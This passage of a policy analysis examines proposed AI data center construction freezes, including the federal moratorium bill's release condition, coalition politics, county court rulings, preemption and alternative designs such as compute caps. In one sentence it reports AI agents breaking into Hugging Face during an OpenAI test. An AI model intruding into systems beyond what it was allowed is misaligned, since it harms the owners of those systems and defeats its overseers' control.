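The safety advocates who criticized the Sanders proposal thought that many of the environmental complaints were wrong, and worried that the proposal would lead voters and politicians to see AI safety as one more left-wing cause. That could make it harder to pass a law on training or negotiate a treaty. So far the evidence is mixed. Opposition to data centers is popular in both parties, and voters backed limits almost everywhere in November. But an issue can become partisan quickly once national politicians adopt it, and Sanders is strongly identified with the left.

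Masley worries instead that politicians could get credit for being tough on AI by supporting a data center freeze that leaves training untouched. Someone who later proposed rules for the most capable models would be asking for a second AI bill, and voters might think the first had dealt with the problem. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) suggests that AI companies may even be counting on this, because they can accept losing many proposed sites if the fight keeps opponents away from larger questions about AI.

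Writers on the left disagree about this too. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues it won't produce democratic oversight of AI. One can also favor slowing AI and oppose a construction freeze. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States work with China on guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants Congress to ensure companies can build data centers in America.

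Nobody yet has good evidence on whether people who join a data center campaign go on to support rules for AI models. Masley thinks polls show that most opponents are motivated by the data centers' effects on the environment and the economy, and OpenAI's October survey is consistent with this. But Masley also sees these people as potential allies, and thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if it came with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. The alliance looks much more useful if it leads to national limits than if it produces many more county freezes.

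### What the allies do once they are satisfied

Spotlight PA describes the opposition as a series of distinct fights, and different things would satisfy the people in them. Honor the Earth and two other Indigenous-led groups have called for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands, while the Citizens Action Coalition wants a moratorium across Indiana on very large new AI data centers. A resident who joined because of noise may drop their opposition once the developer moves the generators.

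Suppose that 60 percent of a state's voters support a freeze: 35 percent because of their electricity bills, 15 percent because of water and noise, and 10 percent because of AI itself. The state then adopts a tariff that makes data centers pay their own costs, and the share who support the freeze because of their bills falls from 35 percent to 7 percent. Total support is now 32 percent, and the freeze will probably end even though the voters who were worried about AI still support it.

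Some allies may be harder to satisfy, because many residents won't trust a company's promise about their bills and an organization that has won one campaign often looks for another. Food & Water Watch already supports a federal bill that includes a safety condition, which suggests that at least some environmental groups will accept one as part of a package. But these groups haven't yet had to choose between that condition and a deal on power and water. If Congress offered them strict environmental rules in exchange for dropping the safety condition, many would have achieved most of what they set out to do.

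AI safety advocates therefore have the most to offer, and the most to gain, before the other members of the coalition get what they want. A few have suggested asking friendly county officials to add a clause against untested AI models to a data center ban, even though a county probably couldn't enforce the clause. They expect the state to challenge it and hope the dispute will at least get people to think about what counts as an untested model.

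## Freezes that include a safety condition

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national freeze on data center construction that could not be lifted just by making data centers cleaner. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill in the House in June, and WilmerHale describes the two versions as identical.

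### What the federal bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. New York's Act spares projects already under construction, but the federal bill would stop half-built data centers too. The number of new data centers opening would therefore fall almost at once. Putting newer chips into an existing data center would probably count as upgrading. Replacing a cooling tower with dry coolers might count as well, because the bill has no exception for improvements that save water.

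Computing power in the United States would therefore hardly grow while the freeze lasted. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a year without growth delayed an AI lab by about seven months, or by less than two months if computing power jumped back to its old trend afterwards. But the bill doesn't limit training in existing data centers.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other AI data center hardware to any country without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building the same sites abroad. "Comparable" refers to the whole list of laws that Congress must pass to end the freeze, so a country with strict AI safety rules but no policy on job losses might not qualify. The export ban has no end date and would continue after building resumed in the United States.

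### The release condition, clause by clause

Section 3(b) sets out the release condition. Building could resume only after Congress had enacted one or more laws that together do all of the following:

- They require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that the products are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
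- They ensure that workers benefit from AI, including through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- They ensure that data centers built or upgraded after the freeze don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities must be able to reject a project, governments may not subsidize it, and it must create union jobs.
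- They expressly end the moratorium.

Clean power could not end this freeze, because its environmental terms are rules for data centers built after the freeze ends. The 140-megawatt site in the earlier example, which has dry cooling and clean power in every hour, would have to wait like any other, and its owner could do nothing to end the freeze sooner.

Congress could meet the bill's safety condition by passing a law, without anyone achieving a result in AI safety. The first clause requires a review "for the purpose of" making sure that products are safe, so creating the review would satisfy it, even if no model had yet passed. The bill doesn't name an agency, a test or a standard of proof. American drug law also uses the words "safe and effective", but it requires clinical trials, and the bill has no equivalent.

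The review would also come late, since it applies to products before their release. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally, for instance to automate its own AI research, without review. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, which a product review might never have covered. OpenAI's own framework is stricter because it requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models.

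The last clause prevents an argument over whether the new laws are good enough. If Congress passed everything on the list but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, the freeze would continue. A later Congress could also end the freeze with a single sentence, without passing anything else on the list, because one Congress can't bind the next.

Ending the freeze would still take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Because the freeze continues by default and a large minority of senators can usually block a bill, opponents of AI might be able to keep it in place for years.

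The default works only once. Suppose Congress creates a strong approval system in 2028, ending the freeze, and a new Congress abolishes the system in 2029. The freeze would not come back, because the bill does not require it to return if Congress repeals or suspends the approval law. Data centers started in the meantime could still open.

The bill's reporting rules also mostly address concerns other than AI safety. Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would have to publish each AI data center's water use, energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and financing. The secretary could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections to check the figures. None of the required items covers how much computation a site uses for training or how its models perform in safety tests, so the government might know very little about the AI at these sites by the end of the freeze.

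### Two test cases

Suppose first that Congress passes a weak approval law. It creates a federal office with twenty employees, which has 30 days to review each AI product and relies on the developer's own tests. The same package deals with jobs, utility bills and subsidies, and expressly ends the freeze. Construction resumes, the office approves every product it reviews, and alignment is no closer to being solved.

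Someone might sue, arguing that this law doesn't "ensure" anything. The suit would probably fail, because a later law that plainly ends the freeze overrides an earlier one that set conditions for ending it. Congress could rewrite its condition, whereas the governor's office in Texas had to rely on the weakest reading of its own.

Suppose that researchers solve alignment in 2029 and Congress passes an excellent approval law but can't agree on the labor terms. Construction stays frozen even though more capable AI would be safe. Solving alignment might even make the labor terms harder to meet, since companies would replace more workers with AI they could trust.

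Someone who supports the freeze mainly to protect workers might accept this outcome, but for someone who supports it only because of catastrophic risk, it is as pointless as waiting for gas turbines. Congress could drop the labor terms if it had the votes. So in both cases the freeze ends when enough legislators want it to, and the state of alignment research matters only as far as it changes their minds.

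### Purser's criticism and a reply

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks Sanders is sincere about AI risk but has chosen the wrong tool. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she calls the release condition "a progressive policy grab bag". She argues that putting safety, jobs and electricity bills into one unwieldy measure makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them.

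Purser also doubts that the freeze would restrain AI. It would regulate buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow AI development, and she thinks too much could go wrong between those steps. Governments can control the rare materials that nuclear weapons programs need, but data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are hard to get. During Singapore's freeze, companies built in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia instead.

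The comparison with Singapore is weaker than it looks because Singapore is a small market, while the United States has the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Singapore also didn't stop anyone from sending chips to its neighbors, whereas the federal bill would restrict chip exports. But Purser would rather use America's control over advanced chips to get other countries to cooperate on AI safety than to advance American labor and environmental priorities. She also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips.

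She also complains that the bill covers too much. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and ordinary cloud data centers can also exceed 20 megawatts and 20 kilowatts per rack, so the freeze could delay buildings meant for online banking or video streaming. But a narrower definition would be easy to evade, because the owner of an ordinary data center could switch to AI later.

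Purser would have Congress govern AI directly. Congress could protect whistleblowers, improve unemployment insurance, and fund an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of the most capable models. Mandatory evaluations would come closer to a safety condition than anything in section 3(b), although Congress would still have to decide what happens to a model that does badly.

A reader's comment below the essay defends the bill as a way to build a coalition. The commenter argues that people who join because of electricity costs might listen to a warning about AI from someone who also took those costs seriously. The comment cites the campaign for more housing, which brings together developers, free marketeers, young renters and some socialists. The commenter hopes that a later version of the bill will include more of Purser's ideas.

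This argument defends the bill as a message, so it doesn't address the objection that the freeze would work badly as a law. The housing comparison also has a weakness. Free marketeers and socialists may dislike each other, but both want more homes, so every new building gives both some of what they want. Supporters of a data center freeze agree that building should stop but not on when it should restart, and the coalition could split when that question had to be decided. Food & Water Watch's support for the bill is some evidence that the coalition could hold together.

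The safety language may be the first part that politicians drop. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, mentions threats to "long-term economic and social stability" where the bill itself and the Senate sponsors' March summary mention threats to "the future of humanity". One press release is only slight evidence, however.

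### Where the bill stands

Neither version has become law. The U.S. Senate referred its version, S. 4214, to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The House version, H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It started with nine Democratic cosponsors. In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

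The midterm elections have somewhat improved the political prospects for a freeze. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Sanders told them after the vote that there were "no more excuses". In the same week, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a data center moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley has worked on both electricity costs and the dangers of autonomous AI agents, so a bipartisan bill with some kind of safety condition is at least imaginable. His call is also slight evidence against Purser's worry that a moratorium led by progressives would turn AI safety into an issue for the left.

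President Donald Trump is a bigger obstacle to a national freeze. The day after New York adopted its freeze, he demanded that the state reverse it (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). A national freeze would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and the bill has only nine cosponsors.

### Could a state or county add a safety condition?

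A state or county could write an AI safety condition into a freeze, but might have trouble defending the condition in court. Local governments zone land to protect public health, safety and welfare. State agencies issue permits under laws about air, water and wetlands. Those powers fit complaints about noise and exhaust gases because the harm comes from the building or its equipment. If an agency withheld a stormwater permit until researchers solved AI alignment, it would be using a law about runoff to regulate software.

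A state legislature has much more freedom to set conditions on a freeze than a county or an agency. New York and California already regulate AI developers directly, and either could pass a law that stopped data center permits until, for example, a panel of scientists certified that the newest models were safe. A county has only the powers its state gives it, as Hill County, Texas, found.

Time limits are also a problem. California lets a county adopt a 45-day emergency freeze and then extend it, up to a total of about two years. In October, Mendocino County extended its freeze to 2028 and exempted sites of up to 3 megawatts. The one supervisor who voted against the plan called the threshold, worked out over lunch, "not fully developed" (Coryell, 2026, *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*).

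If researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving alignment, as in the earlier illustration, a two-year freeze has an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of expiring before they succeed. To wait longer, a county would have to change its permanent zoning rules, which would require a lasting reason related to land use.

### The Imperial County case

The best guide to how a court might treat such a condition comes from Imperial County, in the desert east of San Diego. The county adopted a 45-day freeze in June 2026, and Sebastian Rucci, a developer planning a very large data center there, sued. In July the county extended the freeze to a year, during which staff could process applications but not approve them (inewsource, 2026).

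Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled for Rucci's company in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), dated 21 August. California law allows an emergency freeze only if the ordinance identifies a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare and finds that approving permits would result in that threat. Jones ruled that neither of the county's ordinances did this.

The June ordinance stated only that new permits "may result" in data centers that conflicted with rules the county was still considering. The July ordinance changed this to "would result" and added that staff would otherwise issue the permits administratively and development was "otherwise imminent". Jones accepted this, but a conflict with rules that don't exist yet isn't a threat to health, and the county had still described the harm only as "concerns regarding adverse effects" and "potential harms".

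Jones wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how the approvals would threaten the public, the court would not have reweighed those facts or decided whether they were true. A county could probably still impose a freeze under this standard by stating that a project's generators would push air pollution above a legal limit near a school.

A county worried about AI would have to state that approving a particular data center would result in a current and immediate threat of catastrophe. It could quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, whose estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" appears in the federal bill. A judge might accept the estimate and still reject the ordinance, because the data center would take years to build and the danger would come from models that nobody had trained yet. The link between one data center and the threat would also be weak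 if, as Narayanan estimates, even a statewide ban would delay AI progress by only hours.

Ten days after losing the case, Imperial County (2026) announced that its staff were drafting a new moratorium to address the court's objections. *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that the supervisors voted on 6 October to reinstate a temporary freeze. Rucci couldn't simply build in the meantime, because another judge had overturned the project's approval. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that the county had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review. Opponents of the data center could therefore fall back on an ordinary environmental law when the freeze failed, but California's land-use rules offer no equivalent to people worried about AI safety.

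### Federal preemption

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws that conflict with it. As of late November 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws in general. The administration had tried to limit them through executive action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order from December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that existing federal law preempts some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state AI laws.

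No court had settled the question by then, but a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were still pending.

A safety condition could therefore make a state's freeze more vulnerable. The task force has little reason to challenge a freeze over water or the grid as an AI law, because it is a land and utility measure. A clause about whether AI models are safe would make the freeze look more like an AI law. WilmerHale expects developers to challenge data center restrictions in general under the First Amendment, the commerce clause and federal preemption, and rules about what a site may compute would give them more grounds for those claims. A careful legislature would write the safety clause so that the rest of the freeze survived if a court struck down the clause.

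Congress may soon limit the safety conditions that states can attach to a freeze. A draft that circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That ban might well prevent a state from requiring developers to pass an outside audit before it lifts its freeze, but it might not prevent the state from relying on its own scientists.

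In November, however, one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. A state's safety condition would be more likely to survive under that version, though a court might have to decide whether stopping a data center from being built protects people from AI.

### Three ways to combine the conditions

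Congress has the clearest authority to join environmental and safety conditions, and it could do so in at least three ways.

| Design | What ends the construction freeze | What limits training | What it asks of environmental allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One freeze with both conditions | Environmental and safety conditions are both met | Only the shortage of new data centers | Keep supporting the freeze after their own demands are met |
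| A freeze followed by a training-compute cap | Environmental conditions are met and the cap is working | The cap, until a safety milestone is met | Insist on the cap before they agree to end the freeze |
| Two separate laws | Environmental conditions are met | The AI law, if it passes | Nothing formal, though the AI law may need their help |

The federal bill is a version of the joint freeze with labor terms added. A stricter version would replace the approval law with a safety milestone, such as a safety case accepted by a regulator. But the environmental groups would probably get what they wanted long before the safety advocates did. Suppose that each year the environmental condition has a 40 percent chance of being met and the safety condition has a 10 percent chance, independently of each other. After five years, there is a 92 percent chance that the environmental condition has been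 met (1 − 0.6⁵) but only about a 38 percent chance that both have. There is a 54 percent chance that only the environmental condition has been met, in which case the freeze continues for safety reasons alone.

Some groups would accept that, because they don't want the data centers anyway. Others would end up blocking clean, quiet projects and the wind farms that came with them. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide moratorium that would be lifted for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or involve secret deals, according to Newsweek. A politician with that position would have no reason to keep opposing a project that met those terms.

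Replacing the freeze with a compute cap would let clean data centers open while limiting how much compute developers could use to train a model. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run at the upgraded 140-megawatt site could reach it in about five weeks. The owner would then have to stop that run but could use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models. Environmental groups would get their rules for buildings and wouldn't have to defend a freeze they no longer needed. But they would have to insist on the cap while the freeze still gave them bargaining power. A group that opposes large data centers under any conditions would dislike this design because it would allow construction to resume.

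It would be better to start the cap at once, because a cap that started only when the freeze ended would leave training in existing data centers unlimited until then. The law could also keep the freeze in place until inspectors were able to check large training runs, and the government could use that time to prepare for the inspections. The drawback is a growing compute overhang, because companies would keep adding chips while the cap was in force. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce this danger but not remove it.

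Two separate laws would be the simplest to write and defend in court, and they are close to what Purser recommends. Environmental groups could campaign for power and water rules without taking a position on superintelligence, and safety advocates could support training limits without promising union jobs. New York already works roughly this way, with one set of rules for data centers and the RAISE Act for AI developers.

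The risk is that Congress passes only one of the laws. Energy costs look like the easier subject, but Congress has had difficulty passing a law even on those. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to protect households from data centers' energy costs. They argued that it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. If Congress passes a stronger version in 2027, many opponents of data centers may consider the matter settled, and supporters of an AI law would then have to build a separate majority.

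Safety advocates could ask their allies to wait until both laws were ready, or to include a clause under which neither takes effect without the other. Either approach would protect the AI law, but it would recreate the bundle that Purser criticizes. Households might also wait longer for relief on their bills because Congress couldn't agree on how to test an AI model.
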